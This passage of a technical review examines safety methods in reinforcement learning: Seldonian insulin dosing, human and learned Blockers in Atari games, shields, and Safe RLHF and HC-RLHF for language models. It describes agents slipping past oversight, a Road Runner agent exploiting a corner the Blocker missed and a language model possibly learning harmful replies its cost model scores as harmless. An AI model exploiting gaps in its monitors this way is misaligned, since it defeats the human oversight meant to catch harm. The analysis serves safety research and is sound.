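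For the method that stays close to the old policy, experiments showed this result, but the proof does not guarantee it. The proof allows a shortfall of ε/(1 − γ) times the largest possible return, where ε is how far the new policy may stray (not the tolerance from earlier sections) and γ, which was 0.99 in the experiment, sets how much later rewards count. With ε at 0.1, one of the values tested, the permitted shortfall is ten times the largest possible return, which is more than any policy could lose. A lay user who saw the words "high-probability guarantee" would have no way to know this.

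Satija and colleagues also applied the methods to the hospital records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One measure was survival, and the other penalised treatments that doctors had given fewer than ten times to patients in a comparable state. The software counted how often doctors had chosen each treatment, so nobody had to recognise a bad one.

| Policy, with survival as the only goal | Estimated survival score | Penalty for rare treatments |
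|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary learner | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Method that stays close to the doctors | 66.1 | 13.4 |

The ordinary learner's survival score is implausibly close to the maximum of 100, probably because there was little data on the treatments it chose. It recommended drugs to raise blood pressure in 562 of the 722 patient states in which doctors usually give none. When the user weighted both measures equally, the method that stays close to what doctors do recommended the drugs in 93 of those states.

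The most useful result for a user who makes mistakes came from setting both weights to zero, which leaves a learner with nothing to optimise. The ordinary learner's policy then had a survival score of −89, while the constrained method still scored slightly higher than the doctors. All these figures are estimates from old records, and Satija and colleagues warn against treating the policies as ready for intensive care.

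### Trials with patients

As of October 2026, no trial of a Seldonian insulin algorithm in people was known. However, UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) reports that the FDA approved a trial of a reinforcement learning feature in an automated insulin system. The system combines a phone app, a glucose monitor and a pump, and is meant to deliver insulin without any input from the patient.

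The trial had 16 participants, who were to spend 18 hours in a hotel on the system with the new feature and 18 hours on it without the feature, according to BiotechHunter's copy of the registry entry, *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming Added to Existing Control*. UVA Health advertises a later study to adults with type 1 diabetes, *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming Added to an Existing Fully Automated*, which lasts about nine weeks for each person.

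Another University of Virginia trial, now complete, is closer to the setting of the 2019 experiment. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *InsuLearn Feasibility With Type 1 Diabetes Patients Under MDI Therapy* describes a plan for 12 people who inject their insulin to collect data at home for four weeks. Software then used these data to optimise their doses, and each participant spent 24 hours in a comparison of the new doses with usual care. In the simulator, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never changed a policy with less than about four weeks of data, so with a similar safety test many of these participants would probably have received No Solution Found.

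None of these trials is described as Seldonian, and none tests whether a doctor or patient can steer the software by marking bad days. The researchers protected participants in other ways, including testing in simulation first, keeping sessions short and gradually increasing the length of use. Such a programme could add a Seldonian safety test with fairly little extra work, and change a patient's doses between visits only if the change passes. This would show how often a real patient's records support a change, which the simulator cannot show.

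## A person who blocks catastrophic actions while an agent learns

The insulin algorithm learned which settings were dangerous from days when the patient had already used them. Some harms, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, are too serious to allow even once for the sake of learning, so early test cars had a human driver who took over when a mistake seemed likely.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) turned this arrangement into a method for reinforcement learning. An agent (a program that learns by trial and error) proposes actions, and a person blocks the ones that would lead to a catastrophe. A catastrophe is anything the person considers unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For a car learning to drive, hitting someone would be a catastrophe, but driving too slowly would not. The person does not write a formula or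 choose a tolerance.

### From the person to the Blocker

In the experiments, the method had three steps.

1. A new agent starts to play a video game. At each step, the person sees the situation and the action that the agent is about to take. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. The software stores every situation and action, along with whether the person stepped in.
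2. The researchers pause the game and train a classifier, the Blocker, to predict the person's decisions. The Blocker scores each action and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers start with a low threshold, because a missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless block, and raise it only until the agent can learn the game.
3. The Blocker takes over from the person for good, and training continues at full speed.

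In principle, the person can stop blocking actions once the Blocker performs well on held-out data. This check resembles the Seldonian safety test, but it sets no failure probability and gives no high-confidence limit on how many catastrophes the Blocker will miss.

### Three Atari games

Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers picked one outcome in each of three games to treat as a catastrophe. A person watched the slowed-down game frame by frame for about 4.5 hours. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours.

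| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on level 1 | More than 10,000 catastrophes, or 5 per 1,000 frames | 0.1 per 1,000 frames |

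The researchers also trained agents that received the penalty but were not blocked from taking the action. They report far fewer catastrophes than without oversight, but the rate did not seem to approach zero in any game. In a shorter conference version, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) give the penalised agents' totals only in charts, with scales that run to 80 for Pong and 180,000 for Space Invaders. The penalty seems to have worked much worse in Space Invaders, where the software limited every reward and penalty to one point.

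In Pong, the penalty was larger than the best possible score, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The penalised agent still caused them because of catastrophic forgetting. Once an agent avoids the bottom of the screen, its new experience contains no more penalties, and further training gradually overwrites what it learned from the old ones. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

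Saunders and colleagues checked this explanation by counting how often a blocked agent still attempted catastrophes, which was about 12 times per 1,000 games. The rate fell to 3 when they switched off learning, and to none when they also removed randomness from the agent's choices. Removing only the randomness did not help. No penalty weight would have been large enough here, which is a different objection to penalties from the one in the résumé example, where the company could not work out the right weight.

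The blocked agents also scored better than the penalised ones and improved faster. In Pong, the same Blocker stopped several other agents from causing any catastrophes, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. So for Pong, at least, the person would not have to repeat the work for each new agent.

### How the method failed in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that runs from a coyote and collects birdseed for points. Agents often learn to cause the catastrophe, the bird's death, because dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of level 1, where they earn more points than they can on level 2.

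An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent began to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker did not block this, presumably because the top of the screen looked unlike its training examples. Deaths rose to 2 per 1,000 frames, compared with 5 per 1,000 for an agent without oversight.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the Blocker. This cut deaths to 0.1 per 1,000 frames, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight but still about 1,000 deaths in 10 million frames.

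A test on held-out data could easily have missed the problem, because the held-out frames came from the agent's early play, before it had discovered the corner. A Seldonian safety test on the same frames would have had the same weakness. An agent that is rewarded for a catastrophe keeps trying new behaviour until something gets past the Blocker.

### Recognising a catastrophe before it happens

A person who blocks actions must know beforehand that an action will cause harm, and must know a safe alternative. The doctor in the insulin study could instead mark a bad day from the finished glucose trace, without knowing which dose had caused it. Suppose the calculator recommends 7 units for a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate. To block that dose, the person would have to realise before the injection that 7 units is too much for this patient and about 6 is right, and someone who knew that would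 have little need for the algorithm.

Saunders and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which the agent can still prevent at the last moment. In Pong, the paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden zone, so the overseer needs no skill at the game. Losing a point would not have worked as the catastrophe, because the decisive mistake often happens hundreds of frames earlier. Some driving accidents can be prevented at the last moment, but others become unavoidable earlier.

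The person also needs enough time to judge each action. In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per frame on average. A game can easily be slowed down to allow for this, unlike traffic.

The overseers were two of the researchers, and although blocking bad actions takes no statistical training, they needed such expertise to judge whether the Blocker had enough examples to learn from. In Space Invaders, the agent learned to stay at the left edge of the screen, where it received no penalties. It hardly ever went under the middle or right-hand barrier, so the Blocker would have had almost no examples of the agent shooting those barriers. The researchers estimated that waiting for enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right. A lay overseer who had stopped every bad shot would have had little reason to suspect that examples were missing.

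### How the labour grows

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time C that a person must spend watching as

C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the time the person needs for each observation, N is the number of catastrophic actions that the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one. The rarer the catastrophe, the larger ρ is. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so

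C = 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

The ratio was this low only because a new agent constantly tries catastrophic actions. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to around 100,000. A safer agent makes the person's job longer because the catastrophic examples come less often. If the researchers had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples to teach a classifier to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is 111 days without a break or 333 eight-hour working days.

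Some catastrophes also happen only late in a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent explores a series of rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and the researchers estimate that a person would have to watch for a year or more. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, watching would take two and a half years.

The Blocker saved a lot of work in the simple games. For Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues compare 4 hours spent labelling 40,000 frames with 125 hours to supervise all 5 million frames of training. At the same labelling rate, 5 million frames would take 500 hours. The difference is probably because the agent chose an action only every fourth frame.

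The formula takes N as given, but N also determines how far anyone can trust the Blocker. By the rule for clean records, the Blocker would have to catch about 300 held-out catastrophic actions without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 1%. To collect that many, a person would have to watch for 11 hours at Pong's early ratio and 278 days at the later one. The true numbers would be higher because neighbouring frames look alike, so they are not independent trials.

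### Asking for help only when it is needed

Saunders and colleagues suggested that the person could take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell examined this idea mathematically in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). In their model, an agent can ask a mentor what to do, and its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. Small risks therefore add up, and an agent that is safe with probability 0.9999 at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps.

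In general, an algorithm provably must either keep asking the mentor for help constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting, where catastrophes can't happen, the agent can ask less and less often while its shortfall relative to the mentor approaches zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic rule: the agent acts alone if its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks. This rule might have caught the trick in Road Runner, because the top of the screen looked so different. But the mentor still has to know what to do in each new situation.

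Most robot training systems still leave it to a human operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and provide the correction, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), for example, the operator also judges whether each attempt succeeded and triggers an emergency reset if the robot gets into a dangerous state. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) count this supervision among the burdens of learning in the real world, but warn that withholding help the robot needs can make it less safe.

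Some newer methods require less skill from the person. *UniIntervene++* describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the moment a person steps in as a negative reward, so the correction itself does not have to be good. By contrast, a robot that only imitates corrections is limited by their quality and coverage (*OHP-RL*, 2026). *GAINS* (2026) allows for inconsistent interventions by estimating the full range of results an action may have and choosing actions based on the bad end of that range. This reduced unsafe exploration compared with existing methods, both in simulation and on two real robots.

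The recent system most similar to the Blocker is *UniIntervene* (2026). Its software estimates how well the robot's attempt is going and takes over with a recovery movement when the recent trend looks bad. A person remains available for cases the software cannot resolve. This trigger responds to signs that the robot is failing at its task, so it could miss harm that the robot causes while succeeding.

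### What shields ask of the user

A shield also checks each action before the agent takes it and substitutes a safe one if necessary. It calculates where the action could lead instead of imitating a person's decisions. This makes it possible to prove that the agent will stay safe, but someone has to define precisely which situations are safe and usually also supply the dynamics, the rules by which actions change the situation.

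*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges that knowing the dynamics relevant to safety is a strong assumption, though one that most shielding methods make. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from earlier data instead, but the user must state the safety requirement in a formal logic. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the user generate a model of the dynamics in simple grid worlds with a single command, without having to read the model. The user must still supply a formal safety property, such as a limit on the probability of ever reaching lava. The command also needs a program that already simulates the environment, and no such program describes a particular patient exactly.

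*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that learns the dynamics during training, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value together with its uncertainty. For each action the agent proposes, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took it and a simple backup controller then ran for a fixed number of steps. The action goes ahead if the whole range of likely situations stays within the safe set and ends in a region where the backup controller can keep the system indefinitely. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

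The user can describe the safe set with several types of constraint:

- A box sets a lower and an upper limit for each measured quantity.
- A convex polytope uses linear inequalities, which can combine several quantities.
- An inclusion constraint requires the system to stay inside such a region.
- An exclusion constraint requires it to stay out of one, such as an obstacle.

The user can also combine limits. In the cartpole task, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, the cart must stay within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of upright. A person without technical training could state limits like these, or a similar one such as "blood sugar above 70".

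The backup controller and its region are much harder to provide. For cartpole, the controller is four numbers that convert the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation into a force. Goodall and Belardinelli computed these numbers, and the region where they work, from the equations of motion, so they had to know the dynamics even though the shield treats them as unknown. For insulin, someone would need a backup that reliably prevents low blood sugar after an injection that nobody can undo.

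### The cost in performance and exploration

Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with several other methods. DMPS is a shield that uses the exact dynamics, and it ran in easier conditions, without random disturbances. CPO and PPO-Lag have no shield and are designed only to keep average harm below a limit. The table gives average scores at the end of training, with the probability of staying safe in brackets.

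| Task | Gaussian-process shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 200 (100%) | 200 (100%) | 200 (100%) | 188 (91%) |
| Balance a pole and move the cart | 31 (100%) | 65 (100%) | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
| Mountain Car, without hitting a wall | 91 (100%) | 81 (100%) | −30 (99.5%) | 73 (88%) |
| Steer around one obstacle, harder version | 23 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 15 (94%) | 34 (0%) |
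| One-legged hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

The effect of shielding on the agent's score varies greatly. In Mountain Car, the shielded agent had the best score of all. But when the cart had to move, it earned only a fifth of CPO's score, while the probability of safety rose from 98% to 100%. These are averages over five training runs, and five runs without a failure cannot by themselves rule out a failure rate as high as 45%.

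The hopping robot's perfect record is misleading because its backup controller worked in such a small region that the shield overrode the agent at every step. The robot still received one point per step for staying upright. A shield that always overrides the agent is much like a Seldonian algorithm that always returns No Solution Found, and a reader could not detect the problem from the safety figure alone.

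The proof limits only the risk at each step. With a limit of one in 10,000, an episode of 1,000 steps can have up to a 10% chance of failure. The proof also assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. They were inaccurate early in training, and some violations occurred. A human blocker, by contrast, provides protection from the start of training, when a new agent is most likely to try a catastrophic action.

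Both approaches let the agent explore more freely than the insulin algorithm, which first tested new policies on old records. A person who blocks only imminent catastrophes leaves the agent free to do everything else. The Gaussian-process shield forbids any action it cannot show to be recoverable, so the agent has little freedom if the backup controller is weak. However, the agent can practise without restriction inside the learned model, where mistakes harm nobody. In the basic cartpole task, it reached the best possible performance more than ten times faster than CPO and PPO-Lag.

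*AnySafe* (2025) comes closer to letting users simply point at a bad outcome. The user shows the software an image of something that must not happen, such as objects lying in a forbidden part of a table. When an operator used a robot to sweep chocolates across the table, the software stepped in only when the chocolates came close to the area in the image. The user could change the forbidden area by supplying a different image, without writing a formula. Engineers still had to build the system, and its test had 30 recorded runs. Even if every run had gone well, 30 would be too few to establish a failure rate below about 10%.

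## Training a language model under a limit on harmful replies

A person can point out a harmful chatbot reply about as easily as chocolates in the wrong part of a table. Developers of language models, programs that write text by predicting what comes next, have collected such judgments for years because their usual training method depends on them. Language models are therefore an obvious place to try a behavioural constraint that treats harmful replies as the undesirable outcome.

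### Learning from human comparisons

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a model that has already learned from examples to follow instructions. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person says which is better. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score r. The scores rest on the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952:

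Pr(a person prefers reply 1 to reply 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

People should split evenly between two replies with equal scores. If one reply scores 1 point higher, 73% of people should prefer it, and if it scores 4 points higher, 98% should. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices. The language model then answers many prompts, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

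People can compare replies without knowing statistics or explaining their choices, but a single choice can mix several reasons. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer. One reply refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other answers in full. The full answer is more helpful and the refusal is less harmful, so a person choosing the better reply must first decide how to weigh helpfulness against harm.

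### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers mark each reply as safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The crowdworkers then ranked the replies to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement was 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the marks trained a cost model, which gives harmful replies higher scores. Rankings alone determine only the differences between scores, because adding 5 to every cost doesn't change the predicted choices. The marks set the zero point, because training treats each reply marked harmful as if someone had judged it worse than an imaginary borderline reply with a cost of 0, and each reply marked safe as if someone had judged it better.

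The researchers originally wanted the cost of every possible reply to be at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead. During training, the software raises the penalty weight λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below, so nobody has to choose λ.

This solves part of the problem the company had in the résumé example. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. The very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights did worse than the adjustable one.

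Three rounds of Safe RLHF training reduced the share of replies from the language model Alpaca-7B that crowdworkers marked as harmful from 53% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. This is good evidence that people without technical training can supply the judgments that make a model less harmful. But Safe RLHF gives no failure probability, so a developer cannot know in advance whether a particular run will meet its limit on new prompts.

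### Adding a safety test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, combined Safe RLHF with the Seldonian design. Thomas was one of the researchers. Their method, HC-RLHF, defines undesirable behaviour as

g(θ) = E[C(x, y)] − τ,

where x is a prompt, y is the reply that the language model θ gives, C is the cost model's score, and τ is a limit of zero or below. The training data D are prompts. HC-RLHF then works as follows.

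1. It sets some prompts aside for the safety test (4,000 in most of the work).
2. It trains a candidate on the remaining prompts to earn as much reward as possible while keeping C̄ + K·s at or below τ. C̄ is the average cost of recent replies and s is their standard deviation.
3. The candidate answers the held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the replies. Student's t-test turns the scores into an upper limit, C̄ + t·s/√m, where m is the number of prompts.
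4. If this upper limit is at most τ, HC-RLHF returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found, and the developer can go back to the starting model.

The term K·s makes the training limit deliberately pessimistic, so that the candidate is likely to pass the test. The formula is

K = 4·t/√B + 2·t/√m,

where B is the number of replies in one training step. The researchers picked the multipliers 4 and 2 because these worked well in practice. If B is the 128 replies that their four processors produced together, and δ is 10%, K is about 0.5. Suppose that the costs have a standard deviation of 10 and the user sets τ to 0. Training then aims for an average cost of −5, although the margin in the safety test is only 0.2.

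The researchers prove that HC-RLHF satisfies the behavioural constraint at the chosen δ. Because a refusal counts as safe, the method can fail only by returning a candidate whose true average cost is above τ. It returns a candidate only if the t-test's upper limit on that average is at or below τ. In every failure, therefore, the true average is above the upper limit, which happens with probability at most δ if the t-test is valid.

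The printed algorithm and proof mistakenly use the raw costs as estimates of g and compare the costs' upper limit with zero, which is correct only when τ is zero. Subtracting τ from each cost fixes both.

As in the earlier Seldonian algorithms, the guarantee depends only on the safety test, so a developer could get the same guarantee by running the test on a model trained with Safe RLHF or any other method.

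### Thirty trials and five thresholds

Chittepu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B). To check the guarantee, they ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest, with τ at 0 and δ at 10%. Each run used 1,000 training examples, resampled from the same pool. None of the 30 returned models broke the limit.

The rule for clean records puts the failure rate below 9.5% after 30 trials without a failure, which barely supports the promised 10%. The support is weaker than that because the runs shared data. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show that the test can reject a bad model. Candidates close to the limit would have been more informative, because a faulty test would have passed some unsafe ones.

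In a second experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.2-3B once by each method for each of five limits, using 72,000 examples for training.

| Limit τ on average cost | Safe RLHF | HC-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Met | Met |
| −4 | Met | Met |
| −7 | Met | Met |
| −9 | Missed | Met |
| −12 | Missed | Met |

The table reports only one run per cell, so it cannot show how often either method fails, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison also favours HC-RLHF, because Safe RLHF targets the limit itself, where a small error can put it over, while HC-RLHF targets a level well below the limit. A fairer comparison would lower Safe RLHF's training limit by the same amount, and Safe RLHF might then have met all five limits too.

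A language model also judged the replies to 100 new prompts. The judge is listed as GPT-4 in the main text but as gpt-4o-mini in the appendix. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the judge preferred each method.

| Model and question | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
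| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

HC-RLHF did better than Safe RLHF on both harmlessness and helpfulness, but the evidence is stronger for helpfulness. If the two methods were equally harmless, gaps this large would still arise by chance about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen. For helpfulness, the figures are below 1%. It is not obvious why a stricter limit on harm should make a model more helpful. Some of the gain could come from HC-RLHF's different reinforcement learning algorithm, if the comparison ran Safe RLHF with its original one.

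By October 2026, no test of HC-RLHF on a model with more than 3 billion parameters had come to light.

### What an average cost can hide

A guarantee that a model is "safe" with 90% confidence applies to the average cost of its replies, though a user will probably think it applies to individual replies. Costs can be negative, so very harmless replies can offset harmful ones. For example, nine replies with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +30 average −1.5, which satisfies a limit of zero.

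Later experiments suggest that a limit of zero is easy to meet. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that their starting model had an average cost of about zero before any training against harm, but their cost model classified 45% of the starting model's replies as harmful. After they trained the starting model by Safe RLHF with a limit of −10, the cost model still classified 7% of its replies as harmful.

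*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) includes a model trained only to be helpful, with no constraint. Its average cost was −0.57, so it would also have met a limit of zero. These studies used different cost models from the 30 trials, so a cost of zero may represent a different level of harm. Still, their results suggest that the limit of zero in the 30 trials may not have been very demanding.

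Refusals are also a problem because they leave the developer with the starting model. If nearly half of that model's replies are harmful, a refusal protects nobody. An absolute limit on bad days had the same weakness in the insulin example.

Even without negative costs, an average can hide severe cases. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) gives a short proof of this for how much further training worsens a model's behaviour. If behaviour may worsen by at most 1 point on average, it can still worsen by 20 points on 5% of the prompts while staying the same on the rest. A limit on the average also limits the share of severe cases, but a user would have to work out that second limit, and it disappears once improvements on other prompts can offset the harm.

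### The cost model as judge

All these costs come from a cost model, which only approximates human labels. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the cost models matched human judgments about which of two replies was more harmful 70% to 76% of the time. They correctly labeled replies as safe or harmful 96% of the time in the first round of training and about 85% in later rounds. People judged 2.45% of the final Safe RLHF model's replies harmful. A cost model that mislabels about 15% of replies is too inaccurate to reliably confirm a rate that low.

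The cost models in HC-RLHF have a further weakness because Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained them only on the rankings, without the safe and harmful marks. The researchers still treat costs above zero as harmful, but rankings don't determine which replies should score above zero. Each ranking also compares two replies to the same prompt, so the rankings don't directly determine how the cost of a medical answer compares with the cost of an insult. A neural network will usually apply a similar scale across prompts, but the average cost over all prompts depends on that consistency.

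The safety test cannot detect such errors because it uses held-out prompts but the same cost model as training. During training, the language model was rewarded for replies that the cost model scored low. If it found a kind of harmful reply that the cost model scores as harmless, replies of that kind will pass the test too. The bird in Road Runner found a gap in the Blocker in much the same way. Chittepu and colleagues describe this risk for reward models, whose scores can keep rising while the replies get worse, but the theorem takes the cost model as given.

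In ordinary use, too, models with almost the same average cost can differ in how harmless others judge their replies to be. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* reports an average cost of −3.03 for its own method and −2.97 for Safe RLHF. Replies from the paper's method beat the starting model's on harmlessness in 82.1% of comparisons, while those from Safe RLHF did so in 76.5%.

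The independent evidence that HC-RLHF reduces harm comes from another language model. Human labels trained the cost model, but the reported results include no human count of harmful replies from the finished models. Safe RLHF included a human count of harmful replies but offered no safety guarantee.

### The assumption about bell curves

The theorem for HC-RLHF also assumes that the costs follow a normal distribution. The costs from Dai and colleagues' model formed two clusters, one for safe replies and one for harmful replies, rather than a single bell curve. The average of 4,000 costs will usually be close to normally distributed anyway. But if a few replies are extremely harmful, the t-test can be too lenient, as it was with rare bad days in the insulin example.

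By the standard of Thomas and colleagues, HC-RLHF is therefore quasi-Seldonian, although its results appear under the heading "Seldonian Guarantee".

The paper's appendix gives Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which requires the costs to have upper and lower bounds. A designer could impose these by capping the scores at −20 and 20. With 4,000 prompts and δ at 10%, Hoeffding's margin would then be about 0.7. This is much smaller than the differences between the five limits the researchers tried, so here they could have avoided the normality assumption with little drawback. However, a reply with a true score of 50 would count as only 20, which again understates the most severe harm.

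Whichever margin the designer uses, the guarantee holds only while users send the kinds of prompts that are in the data.

### Who sets τ

Chittepu and colleagues call τ a user-specified limit, but it is hard to see how a person without technical training would choose it. Unlike the hiring manager's tolerance, which is measured in points of aptitude, τ has no units that a user can understand. A hospital manager would not know what an average cost of −9 means, or whether −12 would be noticeably better.

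If the cost model's zero is properly fixed, the Bradley–Terry formula converts a reply's cost into the chance that a person would mark it harmful. That chance is 2% at a cost of −4, about 1 in 8,000 at −9, and about 1 in 160,000 at −12. People could not see the difference between the last two, yet these were the limits at which the two methods differed. The conversion works only for single replies, because two models with the same average cost can give very different numbers of harmful replies.

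*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* uses −10 to require a ten-point improvement on the starting model. This is a sensible way to compare two methods, but a user can't tell from it how much harm remains. A new cost model might also use a different scale, and then the same number would stand for a different amount of harm. The penalty weight λ had the same defect.

The user's work was also split among several groups. The Safe RLHF researchers wrote guidelines with 14 categories of harm, and crowdworkers paid $7 to $9 an hour applied them. Chittepu and colleagues used the resulting data and chose τ. A clinic that deployed such a model would get a limit on what other people had called harmful, set at a level the clinic could not interpret. If the clinic considered a confident wrong diagnosis worse than an insult, it would need new labels and a new cost model to express this.

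### Limiting the share or the tail

Several newer methods replace the average with something closer to what users care about. Entesari and Fazlyab study what happens when a company trains a finished model further on its own data, which can weaken the model's refusals even when the data are harmless. They measure how much less likely the new training makes each of 5,000 example safe replies. At most 5% of these replies may become less likely by more than a set amount, which was roughly 10% in their main experiments.

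A step function that counts each example as a violation or not gives training no direction to improve in. The researchers therefore replace it with a smooth overestimate, so a model that meets the substitute limit also meets the real one. At each training step, the software changes the ordinary update only if it would break the limit too quickly, and then only by the smallest amount that prevents this.

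The paper reports that the method consistently beat earlier defences on models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, with harmful examples making up half of the training data. A user can understand "at most 5% of the examples", but the other threshold is still technical. The method has no held-out safety test, and because it estimates the limit from small batches, it can break the limit by chance.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* proposes RAD, which compares the distribution of harm scores for the new model's replies with that for the starting model's. Ideally, the new model would have no more replies above any given harm score than the starting model. A developer can also give extra weight to the worst replies, for example by considering only the most harmful few per cent.

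RAD's constraint is weaker than this ideal. RAD sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest, compares the two lists position by position, and adds up the improvements, ignoring positions where the new model is worse. A large improvement among harmless replies could therefore satisfy the constraint even if the worst replies became more harmful. The researchers note that a reduction in risk is guaranteed only if no position gets worse, and say that these increases in cost typically approach zero as training continues.

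| Method | Replies that the cost model counted as safe |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, all replies weighted equally | 92% |
| RAD, weight on one point near the top of the range | 88% |
| RAD, only the worst replies weighted | 97% |

Four other weightings gave 94% to 96%. The paper says that RAD consistently produces more safe replies than Safe RLHF, but two of its seven versions did not. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, with gpt-4o-mini as the judge, the version that weights only the worst replies beat Safe RLHF in 29% of cases, lost in 25% and tied in the rest. RAD also omits the safety test of HC-RLHF, so a developer currently has to choose between a better measure of harm and a stated failure probability.

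The theory doesn't require this choice, because the test can follow any kind of training. Other successors mostly change how developers enforce the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty, while *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) moves the trade-off to when the model writes its reply. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has to train three models, which takes a lot of memory and computation.

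### A test with human labels

A simpler change would bring HC-RLHF closer to the original promise. Developers could keep the cost model for training, which requires millions of scores, and have people mark the replies in the safety test as harmful or not. The user could then set a limit such as "at most 5% of replies are harmful", and the guarantee would no longer depend on the cost model.

Labeling the replies would not take long. Suppose people mark 2.45% of the candidate's replies as harmful, the rate for the final Safe RLHF model. With δ at 10%, about 1,800 labeled replies are enough to show, by Hoeffding's inequality, that the true rate is below 5%. At one minute per reply, that is about 30 hours.

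Labellers disagree and miss errors, and both problems would affect such a test. The test would also count a mild insult the same as instructions for a weapon. The user could set a separate limit for the most serious replies, but would then face the same difficulty as in the insulin example. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies are this serious, people would have to read about 30,000 replies without finding one.

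*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the related problem of finding a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a single prompt. Ordinary sampling from a well-trained model often produces no harmful replies, so it cannot show that this probability is above zero. The paper's method steers the model towards harmful replies to obtain a higher lower bound that is still rigorous. A user could reject a model whose lower bound is too high, but a low bound would not show that the model is safe.

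## When people fail to recognise a bad result

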